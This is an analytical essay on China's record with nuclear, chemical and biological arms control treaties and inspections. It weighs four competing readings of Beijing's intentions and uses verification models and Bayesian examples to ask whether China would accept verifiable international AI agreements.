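# China's arms control and transparency record as evidence about its intentions on AI agreements

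## What counts as arms control, verification and evidence of intent

China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964 and spent the following years denouncing arms control treaties as a scheme by the United States and the Soviet Union to keep other countries weak. China's State Council Information Office says in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that China has since signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties. Over the same period, China has kept its nuclear forces largely hidden and has never agreed to a ceiling on them.

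This record now matters outside the nuclear field because researchers and officials have begun to discuss international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), and few such agreements would achieve much without China. Whoever drafts one has to guess whether China would accept binding limits and let others check what it does with AI. China has never belonged to an arms control treaty on AI, so the nearest available evidence is its conduct towards nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

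### Arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, define arms control as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. These agreements often limit the number of weapons, as the New START treaty did for American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it lapsed in February 2026. Disarmament means getting rid of a class of weapon. Nonproliferation means keeping weapons, or the technology behind them, away from states that do not yet have them. Scharre and Lamberth treat nonproliferation as one type of arms control, while the Congressional Research Service, in *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), lists the two as separate policy tools.

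A government can support disarmament without accepting arms control in the narrow sense, as China's does. Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that President Xi Jinping called for the prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. China still insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it accepts any limit of its own. Anyone who treats the two terms as synonyms will either see a contradiction between these positions or miss the disagreement over arms control.

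People disagree about how much arms control achieves. The Congressional Research Service reports that some in Washington think it constrains American forces while doing little to restrain adversaries, and others think it limits forces and guards against surprise. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule. They argue that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states will give it up, and that even the most successful agreements have had violators.

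### The treaties and bodies

A government that signs a treaty endorses the text and takes on a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratifying the treaty then binds the state to its terms. A state that joins later accedes, which has the same effect as ratification.

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars all other parties from acquiring the weapons.
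- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects nuclear material and plants to check that nobody diverts them to weapons; the NPT obliges the states without nuclear weapons to accept these "safeguards", while the five accept them only where they choose to.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons and has no standing verification system, only a yearly exchange of information among its parties.
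- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects under it.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion but is not in force, because, as the arms control project Deep Cuts explains, nine states whose ratification it needs have not ratified; its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations in the meantime.
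- The Conference on Disarmament (CD), in Geneva, negotiates arms control treaties by consensus, so that any member can block one.

China and the United States are among the nine countries whose ratification the nuclear test ban treaty still needs to take effect. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### The ladder of commitment

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It can use seismometers, satellites or inspectors who take samples. Scharre and Lamberth point out that it need not be formal, since a state's own intelligence services can do some of the checking. Some kinds of commitment require a state to give up far more than others, so it helps to rank them, starting with those that require the least.

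1. A unilateral statement. In 1964 China pledged no first use (NFU), that is, never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. This is declaratory restraint, a promise about one's own conduct that no one else has the means to check.
2. A political pledge, which a state makes together with others but which does not bind it in law. In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states declared jointly that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.
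3. A binding treaty without verification. China joined the BWC in 1984.
4. Remote monitoring. The CTBTO has certified stations in Lanzhou, Guangzhou, Beijing and Kunming, which listen for the shock and sound of an explosion or sample the air for radioactive traces.
5. Routine inspection, a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a site that the state has itself declared. By the State Council Information Office's count, China had received 701 visits from the OPCW by the end of 2024.
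6. Challenge inspection, a short-notice visit at another party's request to any site where that party suspects a breach, declared or not. The CWC gives every party the right to ask for one.

The higher steps are harder for the inspected state to accept because each takes another decision away from it. A government that makes a statement chooses the words and can reinterpret them. A government that hosts a monitoring station knows the station's location and roughly what it can detect. Routine inspectors visit plants in person, but the state drew up the list of plants and has had time to prepare. In a challenge inspection, the state loses both the choice of site and the time to prepare.

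Scharre and Lamberth argue that being open enough to reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses in a state's own forces. An inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are and how well they are protected, which would help an attacker. This is more dangerous for a state with a small arsenal, since it has fewer weapons to lose. At a chemical plant, the worry is more likely to be that inspectors will learn trade secrets.

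The ladder ranks commitments by how much a government gives up or risks by making them, not by how useful they are. A sincere no-first-use policy might do more for peace than several hundred inspections of pesticide factories. What a government stands to lose from a given step also depends on its situation. A government that neither has nor wants chemical weapons loses little by opening a chemical plant to inspectors, while one that is hiding them could lose a great deal. Judging China's record on a treaty therefore requires considering both which step it reached and what it stood to lose by taking it.

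### Why past conduct counts as evidence

Nobody can observe a government's intentions directly, and asking about them helps little, because a government that plans to cheat will give the same answer as one that does not. The remaining evidence is conduct, which is informative to the extent that sincere and insincere governments would have behaved differently.

The number of treaties a government has signed is weak evidence of its intentions unless we know what each treaty required. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten sincere governments would sign a treaty without inspections, and that eight in ten insincere ones would too. A signature then multiplies the odds that a government is sincere by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. If the treaty let inspectors in anywhere at short notice, and nine in ten sincere governments would still sign but only two in ten insincere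 ones would, a signature would multiply the odds by 4.5.

US and Chinese officials already cite each other's record in their arguments. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that Beijing had massively expanded its arsenal despite its assurances to the contrary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The Chinese government likewise complains that "a certain country", meaning the United States, walked out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Reputation also gives a state a reason to behave. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, whom the Los Angeles Times consulted, thought that proof of a secret nuclear test would severely tarnish China's standing as a responsible nuclear power.

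There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this method. A clean record may only mean that violations went undetected. The CTBTO's network can detect explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT and upwards, according to a statement by its head, Rob Floyd, quoted in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026), so a lack of detections is weak evidence about much smaller explosions. Refusals are harder to interpret than acceptances, since a state may keep inspectors out because it is cheating or because an honest disclosure would expose it to attack. China's past behaviour may also be a poor guide to its future behaviour because its arsenal is growing. *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China may not keep the habits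 it formed when its arsenal was small, and even those it keeps for warheads may not carry over to software.

Whether China would accept binding limits on its AI activities is a separate question from whether it would accept verification of them. China accepted a binding ban without verification in the Biological Weapons Convention, and it hosts monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it has not ratified. The passage on military AI in the government's November 2025 policy statement calls for human control of weapons and a broadly agreed international framework, but it does not propose monitoring or inspection.

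### Two sources and their interests

The 2025 white paper is the fullest official account of China's position on arms control. It is the government's third on the subject, after those of 1995 and 2005. The State Council Information Office wrote it for foreign readers as much as domestic ones, to present China as a "builder of world peace" and to blame Washington for the decay of arms control. The paper is a reliable guide to what Beijing wants others to believe and to the positions its diplomats will defend, but an uneven guide to China's conduct. Outsiders can check the figure of 701 inspections with the OPCW and the list of certified stations with the CTBTO, but they have no similar way to check the government's own assessment that China strictly complies with its treaty obligations.

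The annex of treaties that China has "joined" has 26 entries. One is the CTBT, which China has signed but not ratified, two are agreements with the IAEA about safeguards in China, and several are protocols to a single convention on conventional weapons. None of the 26 limits how many nuclear weapons China may hold.

The main source on the other side is the compliance report that US law requires the president to send to Congress every year. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (U.S. Department of State, 2025) covers events of 2024. The department drafts the report from evidence supplied by the intelligence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur. The report uses terms more strictly than press coverage usually suggests. A "violation" means that the United States has determined that a binding agreement was breached,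 while a "compliance concern" means that it has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. The department uses "adherence" instead of "compliance" for promises that are not legally binding.

By that standard, the 2025 edition is milder on China than on Russia. The department judged that Russia was violating the BWC, but only raised a concern about Chinese military research on toxins. In the American assessment, China ran a biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and the department wrote that it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated it. The department also remained concerned about China's adherence to its moratorium on nuclear testing.

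American officials have an interest too, since they are writing about a rival, and readers cannot inspect the intelligence they rely on, some of which is in secret annexes. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that an earlier edition of the department's report offered little evidence and appeared just as the Trump administration was dismantling American arms control commitments. In the 2025 edition, the department found the United States in compliance with all its obligations, so both governments judge themselves fully compliant.

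The published report also omits some of what Washington later alleges. In February 2026 a senior official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020. This was the first direct American charge that China had breached its duties as a signatory of the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The 2025 edition did not mention such a test, as TWZ noted in *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The evidence may still have been classified, or the assessment may have changed, but the public documents do not establish which.

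### Timeline, 1964 to December 2026

- October 1964: China explodes its first nuclear device and pledges no first use.
- 1971: The People's Republic takes China's seat at the United Nations.
- 1984: China joins the BWC.
- 1992: China joins the NPT.
- January 1994: China sends the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty on mutual no first use.
- 1996: China conducts the last of its 45 known nuclear tests and, in September, signs the CTBT.
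- 1997: The CWC enters into force with China as an original party.
- 2008: China and Russia submit a draft treaty against weapons in outer space to the CD.
- July 2020: China accedes to the Arms Trade Treaty.
- November 2025: The Chinese government publishes its third arms control white paper.
- February 2026: New START lapses. A day later the United States accuses China of the 2020 test; China denies it, and the CTBTO reports that it detected no such event.
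- Spring 2026: The NPT's review conference fails, as Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026) report in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.
- October 2026: Unnamed sources describe informal American talks with China about visits to each other's nuclear sites, in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. China's foreign ministry denies discussing them, according to Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты*.
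- 19 November 2026: Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin meet in Shenzhen and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They agree no limits, which Trump calls "a very hard thing" to negotiate in Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.
- December 2026: The three governments are to discuss reducing nuclear risks, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

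## Four readings of China's record and how to test them

As the Toda Peace Institute observed in early 2026, Beijing stresses fairness, equal access to technology and lower risks when it talks about arms control, but avoids commitments on transparency or on the size of its growing nuclear forces. Four competing explanations for this pattern imply different behavior by China under an AI agreement. For example, a government that signs in order to cheat is a poor partner on almost any terms, but one that worries about exposing a small arsenal might accept terms that avoid this.

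### Bad faith

The bad-faith reading is that China signs agreements to bind others and evades them itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put this most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank whose authors are generally hostile to arms control. They argue that China wants international controls on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat". In their view, the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from anything that slowed everyone else down, because it trails in advanced AI.

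McGuire reaches a similar view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. He calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments "poor". He adds that prominent strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) see arms control as a "struggle" in which the strongest countries defend their lead, and that they blame the Soviet Union's decline partly on its concessions to Washington.

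Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, places this in a century of history. She writes that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles on the day it was signed, and that the Soviet Union often deployed larger forces than its agreements permitted. She argues that violators rarely faced consequences because democratic leaders had a political stake in the agreements and did not want to tell voters that they were less safe.

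These writers offer little evidence about China's own conduct under arms control treaties. McGuire does not say which commitments China broke. Dodge and Hochberg draw their Chinese examples from trade and technology, and their examples of cheating on arms control from Germany and the Soviet Union. The German and Soviet cases are a reason to start out suspicious of an authoritarian government, but they cannot show what China did. The US compliance report offers more direct support, though it mostly records concerns about China rather than violations.

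The "struggle" quotation is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as ordinary purposes of arms control negotiations, and shows that the Nixon administration combined all three when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. If seeking an advantage proved bad faith, the United States would have negotiated in bad faith too. China has made much the same accusation against the United States. In 1964 it called the partial test ban signed the year before a "big fraud", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* A *People's Daily* commentary in March 2026, listed in Tracking People's Daily's *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026), promised that China would not fall into an American arms control "trap".

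A bigger problem is that almost any fact can be made to fit this reading. Its proponents can treat China's refusal to sign a treaty as hostility to restraint, and its signature as evidence that the treaty is useless or that China plans to break it. Dodge approvingly cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control is either impossible or unimportant, which no example could disprove. To be testable, the reading has to predict something that the other readings do not. The best candidate is that China secretly violates treaties it has already joined, especially where cheating would bring large gains.

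### Cost

One reading is that China accepts a constraint when it gives up little by doing so or would lose more by refusing. Evan Medeiros, who later worked on China policy in the Obama White House, made the fullest case for this reading in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a history of China's nonproliferation policy from 1980 to 2004. He argued that sustained American pressure, through both sanctions and rewards, did much to get China to restrict its nuclear and missile exports.

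In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs), Tong Zhao argues that Beijing responds more to collective international pressure than to American demands alone, because it wants to look like a responsible nuclear power. He thinks this pressure has weakened, since every permanent member of the Security Council is now building up its nuclear programme. If the cost reading is right, we should expect China to show less restraint in the 2020s than in the 1990s.

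McGuire himself is close to this position. He thinks China would be far more likely to keep an AI agreement if the United States had a wide lead and Beijing feared detection and reprisal. This claim about incentives fits poorly with the idea that China cheats regardless.

The weakness of the cost reading is that anyone can call a concession minor after China has made it. The analyst has to estimate how much a concession would disadvantage China before looking at what China decided. When China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests, against 1,050 by the United States. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, says that freezing this gap locked China's weapons at a low technical level. A defender of the cost reading therefore has to show that staying out would have hurt China even more.

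### Learning

According to the learning reading, taking part in arms control has changed Chinese institutions and preferences. Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard developed this reading in *Social States* (2008), which covers China's behaviour in international institutions from 1980 to 2000. He described three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy a forum's procedures before they have formed a view of them. In social influence, they adjust their behaviour to win approval or avoid shame. In persuasion, some of them come to believe the arguments made in the forum. Johnston attributed China's signing of the test ban mainly to social influence.

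A government that has come to believe in restraint should keep to it even when unobserved, while one that responds to approval will keep to it only as long as its audience cares. The second government's conduct will look much like that of a government weighing the harm to its reputation.

Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that this learning happens through unofficial and semi-official dialogues with foreigners, which since the mid-1980s have trained young Chinese scholars and let missile-force officers observe international nuclear discussions. The Pentagon stopped supporting the semi-official talks in 2019. In an article for a journal that China's foreign ministry supervises, Wu urged Beijing to draw lessons from American and Soviet arms control. Its publication there suggests that the idea is respectable in China, but not that the leadership shares it.

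There are two serious objections. Gallagher (2019) argues in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* that progress came when Chinese leaders believed other nuclear powers were moving towards China's own ideas about security, not from Chinese officials learning to think like Americans. Zhao (2020) points out that China's arms control experts are scattered and lack a strong voice, so little happens without the top leadership's approval. Experts may have learned a great deal without policy changing much. Wu himself mostly writes about nuclear learning as something China still needs to do.

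### The weaker party

On the weaker-party reading, China hides its forces because openness would expose a smaller arsenal to attack. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu 2025) calls China "the weaker party in an asymmetric nuclear relationship" and describes a tradition that maintains a high level of secrecy and puts building capability ahead of reassurance. Wu traces this tradition to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises, Soviet threats in 1969, and a series of test ban proposals that, in Beijing's view, came once the superpowers had done enough testing of their own.

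According to Gallagher's summary of Li Bin, also of Tsinghua, Americans think about "threats" that they can deter by making an attack less worthwhile. Chinese officials think instead about "challenges", including the risk that a technologically advanced country will exploit something China does not yet understand. Gallagher argues that Chinese officials also care more about knowing another state's intentions than about counting its weapons. This would explain why Beijing gives much more weight to no first use than to disclosing warhead numbers.

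*How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (Arms Control Today, 2026) includes a Chinese perspective that explicitly repeats the complaint that Washington ignores such concerns. To address these concerns, Zhao suggested a joint study of whether the United States could build missile defences that work against North Korea without undermining China's ability to retaliate.

China's build-up makes this reading harder to defend. Gallagher wrote in 2019 that China had not yet undertaken a major build-up. According to Wu, the stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and China has been building 320 missile silos. A weaker party might well build up its forces to feel safe, but it should then become more open as those forces become harder to destroy. Wu agrees, but says that Chinese specialists still doubt that the arsenal could survive future American weapons and defences.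 Without some statement of how much would be enough, China could use this excuse for secrecy indefinitely.

Fear of attack also does not explain all of China's refusals. Notifying another country of a missile test reveals very little about where missiles are hidden, yet Wu reports that China has been persistently reluctant to discuss such measures. He blames inherited suspicion of arms control, an explanation that does not depend on China being vulnerable to attack.

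### Why inspection can make both sides less safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) formally model the dilemma on which the weaker-party reading depends. They ask why rivals so rarely agree to keep their arms at current levels, when arming is expensive and such an agreement would usually save both sides money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

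The model has two states, which we can call the inspector and the host. It works as follows.

1. The two bargain over something that both want. A state that would do better in a war can demand a larger share.
2. In each period the host can invest secretly in new weapons. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
3. If the investment fails to produce weapons in that period, the inspector still detects the attempt with probability τ. When the host is closed, τ depends on spies and satellites. Opening up raises it.
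4. With no deal, the host stays closed and arms, and the inspector tolerates this, arms in response or attacks. A deal avoids these costs and so creates a surplus, S, which the inspector can use to reward the host for complying.
5. The host complies only if cheating does not pay. Writing G for what new weapons would gain it, compared with being punished, and δ for the weight it gives to the next period, the condition is:

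δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward the host stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because the inspector catches the attempt. The condition sets a minimum for τ. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

6. Openness can also give the inspector a military advantage. Above some level of τ, the inspector would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. This maximum is the security requirement.

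An agreement is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum, so that inspection can reassure one side before it endangers the other. If the inspector would need a 60% chance of catching a cheat and the host becomes unsafe at 75%, there is room for a deal. If the host becomes unsafe at 40%, there is none, however sincere both sides are. (These percentages are invented.)

Negotiators have run into this problem repeatedly. In early 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a full nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. Inspectors could tell a test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own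 territory. The second round succeeded after American negotiators narrowed access to one production site and found a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

Outsiders can badly misread a refusal to allow inspections, as they did with Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors most at his palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded him. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Saddam was trying to keep the United States from learning how to overthrow him.

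Their model also challenges the bad-faith reading. If inspection carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, even with a host that wanted to cheat, because the inspector would catch the cheating early enough. But the model assumes that the inspector punishes cheating once it finds it. Dodge's history is largely about governments that found violations and did nothing, and the model does not refute her on this point. According to the New Books Network summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can also open the way to agreements.

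### Why a small hidden arsenal is the hard case

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning applies readily to China, though they do not discuss it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one country has 1,000 missile launchers and another has 50. A rival knows where 40% of each force is and can destroy any launcher it finds. After a surprise attack, the large country has 600 launchers left and the small one has 30. If inspections let the rival locate 90% of each force, the large country keeps 100 launchers and the small one keeps five. If the rival's missile defences can stop ten missiles, only the large country can still retaliate.

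The attack could also be conventional. Asia Times describes a scenario that Chinese planners take seriously, in which precision weapons destroy most of the silos and mobile launchers and missile defences intercept the missiles that remain. Analysts disagree about whether this could work in practice.

A small arsenal raises the minimum monitoring a rival needs and lowers the maximum its owner can safely accept. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would shift the balance less. By the same logic, 50 hidden warheads matter more under a ceiling of 100 than under one of 5,000, so the rival will want closer inspection of the country that inspection would endanger most.

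Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to cause more trouble in closed states and at military sites, where inspectors may see things unrelated to the agreement. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so anyone checking the nuclear ones would also learn about the conventional force. Silos are an easier case because they are large and fixed, and satellites have already found China's. A weaker party has a military reason to hide its mobile missiles, but much less reason to refuse to discuss silos that everyone can see.

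### What each reading predicts

The readings overlap, and most people who know the record hold some mixture of them. They can still lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | Bad faith | Cost | Learning | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties joined | Joins those that restrain rivals, then breaks them secretly | Joins when the terms are cheap or staying out is expensive | Joins more demanding treaties over time, with less outside pressure | Joins those that leave its nuclear forces alone |
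| Inspections | Admits inspectors only where it can hide cheating | Admits them where it has little to lose or gets something in return | Becomes more cooperative with experience | Accepts them at civilian plants and refuses them at missile bases |
| Pledges | Drops them as soon as they get in the way | Makes them freely and keeps the cheap ones | Builds them into doctrine and training | Promises not to use weapons first, but discloses no numbers or locations |
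| Proposals | Drafts bans that hurt rivals and that nobody can verify | Drafts bans that cost China little | Adds serious verification over time | Targets weapons that threaten its ability to retaliate |
| Exports | Tightens the rules on paper while sales continue | Stops sales under pressure and relaxes when it eases | Enforces its own rules without pressure | No clear prediction, since export controls do not expose its arsenal |

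China's refusal to accept a ceiling on its warheads is consistent with all four readings, so it cannot help us choose between them. Cases where one condition changed and the others stayed roughly the same are more useful. If American pressure on exports fell and Chinese enforcement continued, that would favor the learning reading over the cost reading. If China's forces became secure and it still refused every form of openness, the weaker-party reading would be much less convincing.

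### How much a single act can tell us

Bayes' rule shows how far an act should move our belief from a given starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with even odds that a government is sincere, meaning it intends to keep its agreements.

Suppose there are 100 sincere governments and 100 insincere ones, and 90 of the sincere and 80 of the insincere sign a treaty without inspections. Then 90 of the 170 signatories are sincere, so signing raises the probability that a government is sincere only from 50% to 53%. A second treaty allows thorough inspections. Only 70 of the sincere governments sign it, because some have secrets to protect, but just 20 of the insincere ones do. Now 70 of the 90 signatories are sincere, or 78%.

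Costly acts therefore tell us more than cheap ones, but only when the cost falls harder on insincere governments.

Twenty easy signatures, each as informative as the first treaty in the example, would raise the probability from 50% to 91% if they were independent of each other. They are very unlikely to be, because a single decision to look respectable could lead a government to sign all twenty. In that case, the whole list would be little stronger evidence than one signature. We should discount China's count of more than 20 treaties for this reason.

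The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so two careful people can agree about every event in the record and still disagree about whether China is sincere. Someone who has read Dodge's history and gives China a 10% chance of being sincere would raise that only to 28% after the costly act.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. In the example, refusing the treaty with inspections lowers our belief in a government's sincerity from 50% to 27%. But if the treaty covered a small hidden arsenal, and only 10 of the sincere governments and 5 of the insincere ones would risk signing, a refusal would lower our belief only from 50% to 49%. China's refusal to open its missile bases is close to this second case. Its reluctance to discuss launch notifications is stronger evidence of insincerity, because notifications would expose very little.

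## Which treaties China joins: the NPT in 1992, the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 and those it stays outside

China refused to join the NPT for more than twenty years, then joined in 1992 without asking for any change to the 1968 text. Because the treaty was the same, the explanation must lie in China or in the world around it. Conventional arms agreements are a second test of the four readings, because China has joined some and stayed out of others that cover much the same weapons.

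### From rejection to accession

When the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, China called it discriminatory and refused to sign, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. China had already condemned the 1963 partial test ban as a fraud. Its declared policy in the 1960s was to support the spread of nuclear weapons as a way of "breaking the hegemony of the superpowers", according to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*.

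Self-interest alone does not easily explain China's refusal to join the NPT before 1992. The treaty recognises any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, so China would have been one of the five allowed to keep their weapons. France was in the same position and also declined to sign, but unlike China, it said that it would behave exactly as a member would.

China entered nuclear diplomacy gradually after taking its seat at the United Nations in 1971. It joined the Geneva disarmament forum around 1980 and the IAEA in 1984, and that year it pledged to export nuclear goods only under international safeguards. In September 1988 it signed an agreement allowing the IAEA to apply safeguards inside China. The agreement took effect a year later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

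These voluntary safeguards are much narrower than those in a country without nuclear weapons, where they must cover all nuclear material. China offers the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. This counts as routine inspection on the ladder of commitment, but China decides which facilities to list and leaves out its weapons plants.

After joining the NPT, China agreed in 1993 to notify the IAEA of all its imports and exports of nuclear material. In December 1998 it signed an Additional Protocol, promising to report its nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, according to an official text in the Nautilus Institute's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. In other countries, inspectors use such protocols to look for secret weapons work. China's weapons programme is already known, so its reports are mainly useful for tracking what its customers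 are doing.

China's decision to join the NPT became public on 10 August 1991, when Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had agreed in principle to join. In the Japanese record of the meeting, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991), Li said that China was already following the treaty in practice. He asked Japan to press other nuclear powers to promise no first use, but said this was not a condition for joining. Chinese legislators approved the decision that December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991). China formally acceded on 9 March 1992, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

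### Why China changed its mind

Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, reconstructed the decision to join the NPT from interviews with Chinese officials and a small number of published articles. He found that the internal debate began in late 1987 or early 1988. By then, Chinese specialists had noticed that although their government opposed the treaty on principle, it had already made separate promises that were much the same as the treaty's, so it would lose nothing by joining.

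Changes abroad strengthened the specialists' case. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and were making progress on cuts to long-range ones. This weakened the Chinese complaint that the superpowers restrained others while arming themselves, and Medeiros thinks it did a lot to win over the Chinese military. Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia joined the NPT during the 1980s, which made it harder for China to oppose the treaty on behalf of developing countries. Some Chinese writers also hoped the treaty would help keep Japan or Taiwan from building nuclear weapons. China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors, and NPT membership was a key condition for putting a 1985 trade agreement with Washington into effect.

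These arguments still had not led to a decision by June 1989, when the army's killing of protesters in Beijing left China diplomatically isolated. Medeiros says that China's immediate reason for joining was to escape this isolation, and that this reason carried particular weight with senior leaders.

Japan's role is easiest to see in the timing of the announcement, which Beijing clearly chose to coincide with Kaifu's visit. Kaifu was the first head of government from a major industrialised democracy to visit Beijing since the 1989 killings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. Japan provided about 70% of the development aid China received and had suspended much of it in 1989. During the visit Kaifu announced $1.5 million for flood relief, and the two sides discussed some $6 billion for economic and agricultural projects. But Beijing had probably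 decided to join the treaty before the visit. In June, Chinese officials had told an American envoy, Reginald Bartholomew, that they were "seriously considering" it, which Medeiros reads as a diplomatic signal that a decision was imminent.

Medeiros argues that France's decision to join the NPT affected only the timing of China's accession, because the Chinese debate had already been under way for about three years. A common explanation is that China followed France. France announced in June 1991, without warning Beijing, that it would join, which threatened to leave China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. China completed its accession five months before France did.

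The exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 explains even less. Medeiros does not list it among the causes, and it came too late to have started the debate or led China to send observers to the NPT review conference in August 1990. The Gulf crisis did give Beijing another way to repair its standing, by abstaining when the Security Council voted on using force against Iraq.

Medeiros's account depends heavily on what officials remembered roughly ten years later, and they had an obvious reason to describe a considered change of policy rather than a concession made under pressure. But some of the evidence predates the isolation. In June 1988, Yu Zhiyong made the argument about new nuclear states in East Asia in a Chinese journal, and China signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA that September. Medeiros's account is also more credible because his dissertation mainly argues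 for the influence of American policy, yet he does not make American pressure the main cause here.

China's accession to the NPT therefore supports both the view that it learned to value the treaty and the view that it weighed the burdens of joining against those of staying out. Learning explains why specialists had come to favour the treaty before 1989, but they could not get the leadership to adopt it. The leaders acted once staying outside had become damaging to China. Joining required little of China, but that was not enough by itself, since it would have required just as little several years earlier.

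China's accession to the NPT in 1992 is much weaker evidence of sincerity. China was isolated, short of aid and about to become the last nuclear power outside the treaty, so even an insincere government would have had nearly the same reasons to join.

China's accession to the NPT shows that Beijing can drop an objection it has presented as a matter of principle, since the treaty was as unequal in 1992 as it had been in 1968. Chinese officials still demand "nondiscriminatory" rules on technology exports, and the NPT precedent suggests that this demand need not be final. However, Beijing took 23 years to drop its objection to the NPT.

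### What the treaty required

As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China took on three main duties when it joined the NPT. It must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help countries that lack them to build their own. It may supply such countries with nuclear material and specialised equipment only if the material is under IAEA safeguards. It must also negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

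The NPT did not limit the size of China's arsenal, stop China from producing more material for weapons or require it to admit inspectors. The treaty did not ban nuclear tests either, so China could join in 1992 and keep testing until 1996.

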